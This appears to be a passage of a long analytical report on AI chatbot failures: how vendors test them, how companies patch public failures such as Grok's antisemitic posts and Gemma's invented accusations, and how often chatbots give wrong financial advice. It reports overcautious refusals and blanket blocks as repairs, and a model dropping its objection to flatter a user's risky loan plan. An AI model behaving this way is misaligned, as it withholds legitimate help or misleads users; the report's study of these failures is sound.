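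These rules make sense for a company that has no license to give advice. They also don't require the vendor to know what good advice would be. A chatbot that declines every question about money passes them perfectly, even though it doesn't help customers who need it.

### Why a grounded answer can be wrong

A groundedness test would pass the pension answer because it came straight from an old booklet. It can also mark down a true answer.

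Suppose the bank introduced a 3 percent fee for card payments abroad in the spring, but the chatbot's files still include last year's fee page, which lists those payments as free. The chatbot tells a customer that she will pay no fee. She spends £2,000 with her card on holiday abroad and pays £60 in fees.

The old page supports this answer, so the judge gives it full marks. If another chatbot has learned about the new fee elsewhere and correctly answers "3 percent", the judge gives that answer a low score because the page doesn't support it, so the test ranks the wrong answer above the right one.

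| Chatbot's answer | Does the old page support it? | Groundedness | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Free" | Yes | High | No |
| "3 percent" | No | Low | Yes |
| "5 percent" (invented) | No | Low | No |

The last row shows why companies still use the test. Chatbots sometimes invent fees, and a groundedness test can catch these errors without an answer key. It also helps find the cause of an error. If a wrong answer is grounded, the bank should fix its documents; if it is ungrounded, the bank should look at the model or its instructions.

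Promptfoo's test for false sources has the same limit. It fails a chatbot that cites a document or policy that doesn't exist, but it would pass one that cites last year's fee page, because that page exists. To find the error, the bank would have to compare its documents with the fees it now charges. A team that has to report a groundedness score every week has little reason to do this, since removing the old page wouldn't raise the score.

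### Could vendors test each customer's facts?

Vendors don't know what a bank charges, so they have a good excuse for not testing whether an AI system states the bank's fees correctly. If this explains the gaps in their catalogs, we would expect them to sell tests of facts that are the same for every customer, but not tests of facts specific to one company.

Ten of the 15 advice tests that Promptfoo sells rest mostly on general knowledge, such as medicine, arithmetic or the dangers of borrowing to invest. The other five concern phone bills, network coverage, moving a number to another company, emergency calls and the doctors an insurance plan covers. At least some of these facts differ from one company to the next.

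The law may be the reason. Promptfoo ties its billing test to the US Federal Communications Commission's truth-in-billing rules, and its insurance test to preventing surprise medical bills. On a sales page, Promptfoo also says it developed its financial tests with compliance and risk teams at leading institutions, and that the tests produce the documentation bank examiners expect. This suggests that vendors will find a way to test company-specific facts when their customers must answer to a regulator for them.

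The competitor test further weakens the excuse. A vendor doesn't know in advance which companies a customer competes with either, but Promptfoo asks customers to describe their product and has a model write suitable questions. Enkrypt AI does much the same for its brand tests, which depend heavily on the customer's description of its system and policies.

Customers can also supply the facts themselves. Promptfoo lets them write both the instructions for generating questions and the rule for grading the answers. Its example is a shop whose chatbot may not offer refunds after the deadline unless a manager has approved an exception. Our bank could write a rule that the chatbot must mention the best-paying account a customer qualifies for, and give the judge a current list of rates. Microsoft's safety evaluations, by contrast, don't accept additions from customers.

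The test in the refund example protects the shop's money. The shop could use the same vendor tool to test whether the chatbot wrongly refuses refunds, which would protect customers. The shop chooses which test to run.

The rival explanation therefore accounts for why vendors don't sell a finished test of our bank's savings rates. It doesn't explain why they don't all offer a simple template, in which the customer connects a price list and the software generates a question about each price. Perhaps companies that care have already built their own, or perhaps few have asked for one.

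### What customers run

Customers may use very little of what a vendor's catalog offers. Webster and D'Angelo report in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers have used Promptfoo's tools and that 130,000 use them each month. They don't break the figures down by test, so readers can't tell how often developers check drug doses, for example, compared with profanity.

Default settings probably have a large effect on what companies test. Promptfoo's *Getting started* tells users to "stick with 'Default'" if they are unsure which tests to choose. A Microsoft scripting tool also runs Promptfoo's default tests unless the user picks others. A bank that used only these defaults would test for false statements in general but not for bad financial advice.

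By contrast, a setup guide for AI coding agents, republished in SkillsMP's *Promptfoo Redteam Setup*, recommends avoiding the defaults in a first scan and choosing two to five tests that match the product's real risks. It lists the company's own business rules first among the options. Without usage data, nobody outside Promptfoo can tell which advice customers follow.

Companies may also test accuracy with different software. OpenAI's *Red teaming* distinguishes red teaming, which covers misuse and attacks, from "evals", which measure whether a system behaves as intended. Our saver wasn't attacking anything, so her question belongs in evals. A bank could run only security and abuse tests from a red-teaming catalog and still check every savings rate in its own evals. This seriously limits what any comparison of catalogs can prove about the companies that buy from them.

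Promptfoo's sale to OpenAI gives some idea of what large customers want. Webster and D'Angelo founded Promptfoo in 2024 and write that they soon saw tests for security, safety and other behavioral risks as the biggest obstacle to releasing AI products, especially at large companies. OpenAI plans to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents as "coworkers". The risks OpenAI names are hidden instructions, jailbreaks, data leaks, misuse of tools and agents that break company policy. This list covers wrong answers to honest questions only if the customer has written a policy against them.

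OpenAI now recommends Promptfoo in its documentation and offers large companies a managed red-teaming service. It therefore both sells models and supplies the tests that buyers use to compare them with competitors' models. Promptfoo's guide already names OpenAI's GPT-5 as the default judge. Customers can choose another judge, and Webster and D'Angelo promise to keep supporting other companies' models and to keep the software open source. Outsiders will therefore be able to see if OpenAI drops a test that its own models tend to fail, but not if it decides against writing one.

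## How companies repair a failure after it becomes public

When a chatbot's failure gets past a company's tests and reaches the news, the company has to decide how much of the system to change. Suppose our bank's chatbot calls a customer a peasant, and she posts a screenshot. The bank could block that word or edit the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. It could also add a filter that checks each reply before the customer sees it, withdraw the chatbot, or ask the developer to retrain the model. The table lists these repairs from narrowest to widest and compares how each would affect insults and wrong answers about savings.

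| Repair | Effect on insults | Effect on wrong savings answers |
|---|---|---|
| Block a word or question | Stops insults that use that word | Stops every answer to that question, right or wrong |
| Edit the system prompt | Makes insults rarer | Helps only if the chatbot can look up current rates |
| Add a filter | Stops most insults, in any wording | Helps only if the filter has the current rates |
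| Withdraw the chatbot | Stops them all | Stops them all, along with the right answers |
| Retrain the model | Makes insults rarer wherever the new model is in use | Can teach the model to check rates, but not what next month's rates will be |

An engineer can add a block in minutes. Retraining can take weeks or months, and usually only the developer can do it. It may also change other behavior unintentionally. A wider repair is not always better. If the wrong savings answers came from an old rate sheet, replacing that file would fix them, but retraining would not.

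### A block on a name

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT couldn't say "David Mayer". When they asked who he was, the chatbot stopped partway through its answer, erased the text and showed an error message. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, also ended the chat. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* added David Faber and Brian Hood to the list.

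OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold information about some people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Mayer's name worked again about a week after a Reddit user first asked about it, but the other names still ended the chat.

OpenAI did not explain the list, but Hood's name has an obvious history. In 2023 Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue because ChatGPT had named him among the guilty in a bribery case. According to Fortune (2023), his lawyers said he was the one who had reported the bribes. Blocking his name would have been the quickest way to stop ChatGPT from repeating the accusation. But complaints can't explain the whole list. Reporters also tried Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation, and ChatGPT said his name, according to another report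 in the AI Incident Database.

If the block on Hood's name was a repair, it did not remove whatever had produced the false claim. A user who asked about the bribery case without naming Hood might have received the same accusation. The block also affected everyone else named Brian Hood, who would have had to leave their name off a résumé to get help with it.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider repair for the same kind of error. ChatGPT had falsely stated that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence. OpenAI later changed ChatGPT to search current news articles when looking for information. This repair doesn't stop the chatbot from discussing anyone, and it could help many people besides the man who complained. It probably helps private individuals least, because a search may find nothing about them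 to correct the model.

### Google's search summaries

In May 2024 Google brought AI Overviews, its AI-written summaries at the top of search results, to everyone in the United States. Within days people were sharing screenshots of its mistakes. One Overview recommended glue for keeping cheese on a pizza, a tip that came from a discussion forum. Another gave a serious answer to "How many rocks should I eat?", based on a satirical piece that a geological software company had republished on its website.

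Google published its explanation, *AI Overviews*, about a week after the screenshots spread. The company said it had made more than a dozen technical improvements, including limiting satire and potentially misleading forum content, and showing no Overview for some kinds of query. It also said it doesn't simply fix queries one by one. Changes like these can prevent more kinds of errors than blocking the word "glue" would, since a limit on forum content could also stop a bad tip about mixing cleaning products.

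Google says practically nobody had asked about eating rocks before the screenshots went viral. In the earlier model, n was close to zero and v was very high. Google had tested the feature on samples of typical queries before launch, and such a test would rightly have given a question about eating rocks almost no weight. Google therefore started its repair from the examples people found funniest, although it says it looked for patterns behind them.

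Google also reported that fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an Overview had produced a violation of its content policies. That figure covers content that is potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against the rules, so it is not an error rate. A polite summary that gave an outdated savings rate would probably not count as a violation.

The advice from Google's AI Overviews to put glue on pizza came back at least once. In June 2024 The Verge reported that searching for how much glue to add to pizza could still produce a recommendation. The answer now drew on an article by Katie Notopoulos, a Business Insider reporter who had baked and eaten a glue pizza after seeing the original advice. In Business Insider's *Google AI Overviews had the last laugh this year* (2025), Notopoulos wrote that by the end of 2025 she was using Overviews all the time and thought they had improved a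 lot.

One reporter's experience is weak evidence, but absurd answers may well have become rarer. Errors that don't look absurd are still common. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis in which one in nine claims in the Overviews lacked support in the cited source. An unsupported claim may still be true, and the result can't show whether Google's changes helped without a matching figure for 2024.

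In January 2026, the Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews were giving misleading health advice. Searches for the normal range of liver blood tests returned numbers that took no account of a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, so someone with liver disease could have compared her results with them and wrongly concluded that she was well. Another Overview told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. According to TechSpot, experts said this was the opposite of the right advice and might increase the risk of death.

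About a week after the investigation, Google removed the Overviews for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and a nearly identical question about liver function tests. At first, variants such as "lft reference range" still produced an Overview, The Independent reported. Several hours after the Guardian's follow-up story, Ha tried the variants for *Google removes AI Overviews for certain medical queries* (2026) and got no Overviews, although Google still offered to answer the same questions in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search. Two days after the Guardian's story, Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) found that the two original searches still produced no Overview.

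Google may have widened the block within hours of the follow-up story, but Overviews don't appear for every user every time, so a handful of searches can't confirm this. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, welcomed the removals but warned that rewording the question might still bring up a misleading answer.

The episode counts against the idea that companies respond only to embarrassment. An error in a table of enzyme levels is not obviously embarrassing, yet Google acted within about a week once a newspaper had asked specialists to check the table. The episode also suggests that publicity mattered more than the error. According to Ha, Google said its own clinicians had reviewed the Guardian's examples and found that in many instances the information was not inaccurate. Unless the liver answers were among the exceptions, Google removed summaries it considered sound.

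The liver answers probably wouldn't have come to light any other way. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that harm from AI health guidance leaves no record outside the platform, that users have no channel for reporting it, and that independent researchers can't measure it. Removing an Overview protects patients who search later, but it doesn't help someone who checked her results in December, was reassured, and didn't read the news in January.

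### Editing Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on Musk's social network, X. Over the July 4 weekend in 2025, xAI changed Grok's published system prompt to tell it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

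xAI used several repairs within days. It began deleting the posts and said it had taken action "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). That sounds like a filter. It paused Grok's replies the same evening. It also removed the permission to be politically incorrect from the system prompt, as The Decoder (2025) reported.

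Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) covers the diagnosis xAI published late that Friday. An update on the night of July 7 had brought back a set of old instructions, and it was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. Engineers ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see what changed, and concluded that three passages had together led Grok to echo extremist posts. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third told it to be engaging. xAI removed the old code and published the new system prompt.

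This repair is better than blocking the word "Hitler" because it deals with a cause. But a related failure appeared within a week, when users asked Grok 4, xAI's newest model, for its surname. It had none, so it searched the web, found jokes about the earlier scandal and answered "MechaHitler". As with the glue pizza, publicity about one failure led to another.

xAI edited the prompt again on July 15. Willison (2025) records the new wording, which told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them. xAI later added three words to the end of the instruction: "even when asked". An instruction in ordinary language covers the cases its author had in mind, and users soon find others.

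System prompts can cause failures as well as fix them. In May 2025, Grok repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, and xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, according to Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*.

After Grok posted antisemitic comments in July, Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, called filters and prompt changes "Band-Aids" and said a real fix would probably require retraining the model (Value the Markets, *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*). Four months later, Grok wrote a post in French questioning the use of gas chambers at Auschwitz (Adamson, 2025, *France investigates Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot over Holocaust denial claims*). The post later disappeared from X, and Paris prosecutors added it to an existing criminal investigation (Engadget,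 *Authorities probe Holocaust denial responses from X's Grok*). This fits Ringer's prediction, although nobody outside xAI can tell whether the July and November posts had the same cause.

### Withdrawing Gemma

Gemma is a family of Google models that developers can download and build into their own products. Until the end of October 2025, people could also try it in AI Studio, a Google website for developers. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, found that Gemma had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her and given links to news articles that did not exist.

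Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio on a Friday night, hours after Blackburn published a letter to its chief executive (Whitwam, 2025, *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*). Google said it had seen reports of non-developers asking Gemma factual questions, a use it had never intended. It also pointed out in its statement that AI Studio requires users to confirm that they are developers (quoted in Android Central, 2025, *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim*).

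This repair was the fastest of those described here, but it did not change the model. Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) noted that developers could still reach Gemma through Google's API. Google also could not recall the copies people had already downloaded. A developer who sent the model the same question, without rewording it, could have received the same accusation.

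If the problem was, as Google said, that members of the public were using a developer tool to look up facts, then removing public access was a reasonable response. But developers mostly build things for other people to use, so the same false claim could still reach the public through a developer's chatbot.

The timing suggests that Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio for reputational, or at least political, reasons. Senator Blackburn had questioned a Google representative at a Senate hearing about Gemma's false child abuse allegations involving the activist Robby Starbuck before she wrote her letter. Google left Gemma in AI Studio after the hearing and withdrew it after the letter. Three weeks later, in her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), she complained that the company had still not responded meaningfully.

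### Faults that stayed after exposure

A company whose written rules permit a failure can repair it by changing the rules. In August 2025 Reuters described an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that defined which chatbot replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. The acceptable replies included romantic conversation with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies.

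The document also allowed false statements. In one example, a chatbot could tell someone that advanced colon cancer is usually treated by poking the stomach with healing crystals, because no policy required information to be accurate. Reuters reported that Meta had not changed the provisions allowing false information.

Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the document, and Meta removed the passages about children only after a reporter asked about them, which is unusually direct evidence of the effect of exposure. The order of Meta's repairs is weaker evidence, because sexualized chats with children are a serious harm and would deserve to come first even if nobody had heard of them. The document also listed what to tolerate, and Meta noted in it that acceptable replies were not necessarily ideal, so it may have worked on accuracy elsewhere. Meta was revising the document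 but declined to release the new version, so outsiders could not see whether the rule about accuracy changed.

New York City kept its MyCity chatbot running after a worse failure became public. The city launched the chatbot in 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that its answers advised them to break the law. These included answers wrongly stating that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that landlords could refuse tenants who paid with housing vouchers.

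New York City strengthened the warnings on the chatbot's page and left the chatbot online. Mayor Eric Adams agreed that its answers were wrong in some areas and said the city had to fix it. Days after The Markup's article, the Associated Press tested the chatbot with new questions, and one answer wrongly suggested that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment. In January 2026 the next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he planned to shut the chatbot down, as he looked for ways to close a budget gap.

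A waiter who lost part of his tips because of this advice would probably never have known that a chatbot was involved. Like the errors about liver tests, this harm was hard to see until journalists reported it, but New York added a disclaimer, while Google removed the summaries. One explanation is that Google's users can go elsewhere, while a business owner in New York has no other city government to consult. Another is that Google could switch off summaries for a few searches while losing little, but MyCity made errors across housing, employment and consumer law, and removing all those subjects would have left it with little to offer.

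### What the incident records can show

Cases like these are well known because reporters followed them up. Popchanovska and colleagues looked for patterns in a much larger collection of 9,705 entries from three incident databases, each represented by one news article. A language model extracted the responses reported in each article and sorted them into 32 types, classifying 6,893 entries. Each range in the table spans the lowest to highest figures across the three databases, and one entry can appear in several rows.

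| Response reported in the article | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Action by a court, the police, a regulator or a lawmaker | 34–45% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30–43% |
| Disabling or restricting the system | 20–25% |
| Compensation, or limits on selling the system | 13–16% |
| Denial or refusal to act | 3–4% |

The data can't show that companies often investigate, sometimes switch systems off and rarely deny anything. Companies make most technical fixes in private, while lawsuits and fines are public and newsworthy. Journalists seldom write about a company that says nothing, so the researchers expect the figure for denial and avoidance to be too low.

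The collection also can't show whether any repair worked, as Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge. They count a promised fix the same way as a completed one. They also use only one article per entry, typically the first one linked to it. An article from July 9, 2025, could report that xAI had paused Grok and was deleting its posts, but not the surname problem a few days later or the Holocaust post in November.

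Some labels also record the wrong company's action. The entry on the Norwegian man is labeled as involving a restricted system, but the restriction described in its article was Apple's decision to suspend an unrelated news summary feature in Britain. To learn whether repairs last, researchers would have to ask each system the original question and close variants of it, say after a day, a month and a year. Anyone with a list of incidents and access to the products could do this, unless the company had withdrawn them.

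Air Canada responded to a chatbot error with a fix that would help only future customers. The chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after his trip. The airline said it would update the chatbot but refused him the refund, and a tribunal later ordered it to pay.

### Repairs that take away good answers

A repair can also overcorrect and cause over-refusal, in which a system declines or dilutes an answer to a legitimate question because the question resembles a risky one. In two extreme cases, ChatGPT refused to discuss anyone called David Mayer, and a chatbot scolded a Virgin Money customer for typing the bank's name.

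Röttger and colleagues measured the problem in 2023 with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 percent of them outright with its standard system prompt and 14 percent without it. Llama 2 is long out of date, so these figures don't describe current models, but the comparison shows how much a few cautious instructions can increase refusals of harmless questions. The following year, Cui and colleagues published OR-Bench, a much larger test, and found a rank correlation of nearly 0.9 between how often models refused toxic requests and how often they refused harmless ones. Companies were apparently making their models safer partly by having them refuse more requests of every kind.

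Both tests deal mostly with violence, hate, privacy and similar subjects. Refusals about money, medicine or law do a different kind of harm, because the user usually has a decision to make and will make it with or without an answer. If our bank responded to a scandal by having its chatbot decline all questions about savings, the saver with £20,000 might leave her money where it was and lose the same £500 a year as if the chatbot had misinformed her. The bank would be better off, because nobody could accuse it of giving a wrong answer.

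The harm from withholding an answer depends on what the user can turn to next. Someone who searches for liver test ranges and gets no AI Overview still sees ordinary links, while someone who asks a chatbot may see only an apology. A tenant facing eviction on Monday is worse off than either if a chatbot tells her on Saturday to consult a lawyer, because she may not be able to reach one in time.

A repair that makes answers less direct is harder to judge. Popchanovska and colleagues describe OpenAI's announcement that ChatGPT would help people reflect on personal challenges instead of answering directly, as it had before. That seems right for someone asking whether to leave her boyfriend, but someone asking how to get a court order against him needs a direct answer.

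Google's Gemini image generator overcorrected in two ways. In February 2024, users found that it drew people of various races when asked for Nazi-era German soldiers or America's founders. DiResta explains that Google had been trying to prevent the opposite fault, such as showing only men when asked for pictures of lawyers. Within days, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive in charge, wrote that the company's tuning had failed to account for requests where a range of people was plainly wrong. He also wrote that the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and was refusing some harmless requests.

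Google's original aim served users, since a picture tool that shows only male lawyers misrepresents the profession. Its mistake was applying one correction to every request. Correcting only requests for "lawyer" would have left the same problem in requests for "surgeon" and "judge", but it would not have changed how the tool depicted the German army. Google began restoring images of people about six months later, with a new image model.

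### The case for narrow patches

Engineers defend narrow repairs partly because wide ones carry risks of their own, as in Gemini's case, and partly because narrow ones are faster. Suppose our bank's chatbot gets 5,000 savings questions a day and answers 500 of them wrongly. Connecting it properly to the rate table will take 30 days. If the bank leaves the chatbot running until then, 15,000 customers will get a wrong answer, compared with almost none if it blocks savings questions this afternoon.

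The block would also withhold 135,000 correct answers over the month. The bank can partly make up for this by replacing the apology with a link to its current rates. The link would serve the saver better than the chatbot's earlier answers did, and it requires no new technology.

A narrow patch may be enough to fix a problem. If almost nobody asks how many rocks to eat, and the answer never changes, there is little reason to redesign a search engine to handle the question. A patch that stops the immediate damage also gives a team time to look for the cause, as xAI did between Tuesday and Friday. Some companies then turn the failure into a permanent test so that they will notice if it returns.

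Blocking a failure is defensible as a temporary measure only if somebody then builds the wider repair. Once the block is in place, people stop posting screenshots and most of the pressure to do more disappears. A manager with five other problems in the news will not spend the next month on this one. If the block expired automatically after 60 days, she would have to decide whether to renew it or pay for a proper fix. Without a deadline, a temporary block can last a long time. ChatGPT still couldn't say Brian Hood's name 20 months after he complained.

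## Wrong financial advice as a test case

Financial advice is a good subject for measuring quiet harm, because outsiders can check many of the answers and put a price on the mistakes. In September 2026, news reports said that popular chatbots had failed 57 percent of financial questions. The figure comes from *Artificial Authority* (2026) by Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advisers. Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that Saturn has more than 750 advice firms as customers. Those firms compete with free chatbots, and Saturn's chief executive wants Britain's financial regulator to regulate AI. Saturn therefore gains when chatbots do badly, so its scoring is worth checking closely.

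### What counted as a failure

Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions five times each, for a total of 10,890 answers. The questions covered debt, student loans, mortgages, pensions, inheritance tax and retirement planning. An answer passed only if it included every figure, rule, warning and deadline Saturn required for that question. The headline figure excludes one model that has since been retired.

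| Model | Answers that failed |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% |
| Grok 4.5 | 59% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Luna | 58% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Luna (max) | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 (reasoning) | 39% |
| *Average of free models* | *63%* |
| *Average of paid models* | *49%* |
| *Average of all 17 current models* | *57%* |

On hard questions, which combined several tax rules and needed precise figures, 88 percent of answers failed. Even Claude Opus 5 failed 67 percent of these questions. But answers to the easiest questions, which covered general financial knowledge and needed no calculation, also failed 46 percent of the time.

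The scoring rule probably explains much of this. Suppose a question has six required points and a model gets each one right 87 percent of the time, independently of the others. It will get all six right only 43 percent of the time, which is the average pass rate in the study.

Saturn's breakdown of the failures supports this reading. Leaving out a required figure, limit or deadline accounted for 18.4 percent of failures, and other kinds of incomplete answer for 37.1 percent. Invented rules made up 6.1 percent and outdated guidance 2.3 percent. "Wrong 57 percent of the time" is therefore misleading. If each failure has one label, about 32 answers in 100 failed because they were incomplete, and three or four because they contained an invented rule.

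Omissions can still be expensive. If our bank's chatbot had described the saver's account correctly but left out the one paying 4 percent, she would have lost the same £500 a year. But an all-or-nothing score gives a missing caution about investment risk the same weight as a costly mistake about tax. Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* describes one such tax mistake, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 misstated a pension rule. A saver who followed the answer could have faced a £17,500 tax charge.

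### Other tests of money and tax questions

Which?, a British consumer organization, has tested chatbots twice with a gentler scoring rule. In September 2025, it put 40 questions on money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI tools. Its experts gave scores ranging from 55 percent for Meta AI to 71 percent for Perplexity, with ChatGPT at 64 percent. In 2026, it asked five free tools 15 common money questions. Gemini came first with 68 percent, while ChatGPT and Perplexity tied for last with 60 percent. The two tests used different questions, so Perplexity's drop from first to last doesn't show that it got worse.

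In the 2026 test, an answer could earn up to 20 points each for accuracy, honesty, relevance, clarity and ethical responsibility, so these scores aren't pass rates. An answer with no points for accuracy could in principle still score 80 out of 100. The same set of answers could therefore do fairly well with Which? and badly with Saturn.

One of the 15 questions was close to our saver's. Which? asked for the best savings rates. ChatGPT named a product that doesn't exist, Copilot quoted inaccurate rates, and the other three couldn't identify the best rates. The invented product is the most embarrassing of these errors but perhaps the least harmful, since a saver would find out as soon as she tried to open the account. If a chatbot sent her to a real account with a mediocre rate, she might keep her money there for years.

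An older American test shows the same difference. In 2024, *The Washington Post* put 16 questions to the chatbots that TurboTax and H&R Block had added to their tax software. TurboTax's chatbot failed more than half of them, and H&R Block's more than 30 percent. Most of TurboTax's failures were irrelevant answers. When asked where a Californian student at college in Arizona should file her tax returns, it offered general material on renters' credits and filing extensions, according to Thomson Reuters' *Do Not Solely Rely on AI Tax Advice, Says Taxpayer Advocate*. Anyone can see that this doesn't answer the question. H&R Block's chatbot failed less often but may have been more dangerous, because it confidently recommended an incorrect filing status that many taxpayers would accept.

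Intuit, which makes TurboTax, changed how its chatbot chose answers after the Post shared the results. The new version was unhelpful on a quarter of the questions. So Intuit made quick progress on a mundane product failure that involved no scandal, but it knew a national newspaper was about to write about it.

The share of American workers planning to use AI for their taxes rose from 11 percent in 2025 to 26 percent in 2026, according to a survey cited in Shibu's *If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes* (2026). The *New York Times* gave four general chatbots eight fictional cases from a tax company's training materials. On average, the chatbots got the refund or the tax due wrong by more than $2,000, according to *A word to the wise* (2026), The Star's reprint of the article. In a smaller test, NerdWallet's *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes* found that three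 chatbots did well on clear-cut questions but gave inconsistent answers when asked the same question again. These findings don't show whether the tax companies' own chatbots have improved since 2024.

### Four kinds of bad advice

A single failure rate combines errors that need quite different tests.

| Kind of failure | Example | What a grader needs to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | Misstating a pension tax rule | The current rule |
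| Omission | Leaving out a deadline or a better account | A list of what a full answer contains |
| Unsuitable recommendation | Telling someone behind on rent to pay off a credit card first | The user's circumstances |
| Agreement with a bad plan | Helping someone borrow $50,000 to buy cryptocurrency | The whole conversation |

Factual errors are the easiest to test for. In the 2026 Which? test, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. A short program with the current rates could catch this error.

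Unsuitable recommendations are harder because the same advice can suit one person and harm another. Saturn found models advising people to pay off their highest-interest debts first. This is sensible for someone who can pay all her bills, but a tenant who puts her credit card ahead of her rent could be evicted. In the simulation in *AI Financial Advice*, GPT-5.2 told people who had lost their jobs to cut their spending sharply, even when they had enough savings to avoid it.

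A chatbot can also go along with a user's mistake. In 2025, Which? asked chatbots how to invest "my £25k annual ISA allowance". An ISA is a British tax-free savings account, and the annual limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot both missed the error and gave advice that could have led the user to exceed the limit.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives an example in which the user's plan is the problem, rather than a factual error as in the previous case. A user wants to take out a $50,000 personal loan to invest in cryptocurrency, and the model objects. The user replies that he has done his research and only wants help finding a good rate. The model then stops objecting, praises his research and suggests lenders. Every fact about the lenders could be correct, so a fact-checker would pass the answer.

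How often this happens is less clear. *The Price of Agreement* (2026) tested AI agents on financial tasks and found that their accuracy fell only slightly or modestly when users disputed a correct answer. In the experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a standard model flattered people, but talking to it made their decisions more accurate on average when there was a right answer. It also made them more confident. This is good for most users, but the added confidence could make things worse for the minority who get bad advice, because a confident person has less reason to check it.

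### How much money have people lost?

All these tests measure answers, and a bad answer costs nothing if nobody acts on it. Direct evidence of losses is poor.

PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026) reports a 2025 Pearl.com survey of 2,000 American adults in which 19 percent said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. Pearl.com sells access to human experts, so it benefits if people distrust chatbots. The answers could also overstate or understate the harm. Someone whose shares fell may blame the chatbot for bad luck, while our saver would say she had lost nothing. And a survey that asks only about losses can't show whether other people gained more.

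Dext, an accounting software company, polled 500 British accountants and bookkeepers. Half knew of businesses that had lost money through wrong or misleading AI advice, including overpaid tax and fines (Quinn, in *AI Tax Advice Could Sink Businesses, Accountants Warn*). Accountants are a better source than users because they can recognize the errors. But half of them could know of a case even if such losses were rare. If one business in 100 had lost money this way and each accountant had 70 business clients, about half the accountants would know of at least one. A more useful result from the same poll, reported by The Evidence-Based Investor, is that nearly a third of respondents saw mistakes caused by AI every week.

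Anecdotally, Sarah Coles of AJ Bell, an investment company, said some advisers had heard from clients asking whether an odd AI suggestion had already done damage (金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese account of a *Financial Times* report). These clients are exceptions because most people who lose money this way don't suspect it.

Public records add little evidence. The AI Incident Database has an entry on wrong ISA guidance, but it is based on The Guardian's *UK consumers warned over AI chatbots giving inaccurate financial advice* (2025), which reported the Which? test. The entry exists because researchers looked for errors, and it doesn't record any particular saver losing money.

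Complaints to financial regulators, normally a better source, are unlikely to include people who lose money after asking ChatGPT. *The Mills Review*, published by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) in July 2026, found that formal routes to recourse don't cover advice from general-purpose chatbots and that few people know this. About 26 percent of adults trusted such tools for financial advice. The review asked the FCA to study, within three to six months, how people use them for savings, pensions, mortgages and debt, according to Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services*. The study should also examine the risk of harm to consumers, according to mallowstreet's *AI used by third of recent pension and investment consumers*, which suggests that the FCA didn't yet have a measure of that risk.

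The evidence shows that chatbots make costly errors and that some people have probably lost money as a result, but it isn't enough to estimate the total losses.

### What people would do without a chatbot

A chatbot that makes many mistakes could still leave people better off if their alternative is worse. Only about 9 percent of British consumers get regulated financial advice, according to *The Mills Review*, a summary by the law firm CMS. Without a chatbot, most of the others would search the web, ask a friend or get no advice.

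*AI Financial Advice* is the best study of this comparison. Four economists had 1,000 American adults write their own requests for advice, simulated what would happen to people who followed GPT-5.2's answers every year of their adult lives, and compared the results with how people actually manage their money. Many real people of all ages have almost no savings, but virtually everyone in the simulation had more than $10,000 by age 30. The simulated people also held shares through diversified funds, with little in single stocks or cryptocurrency, and reduced their risk after 45.

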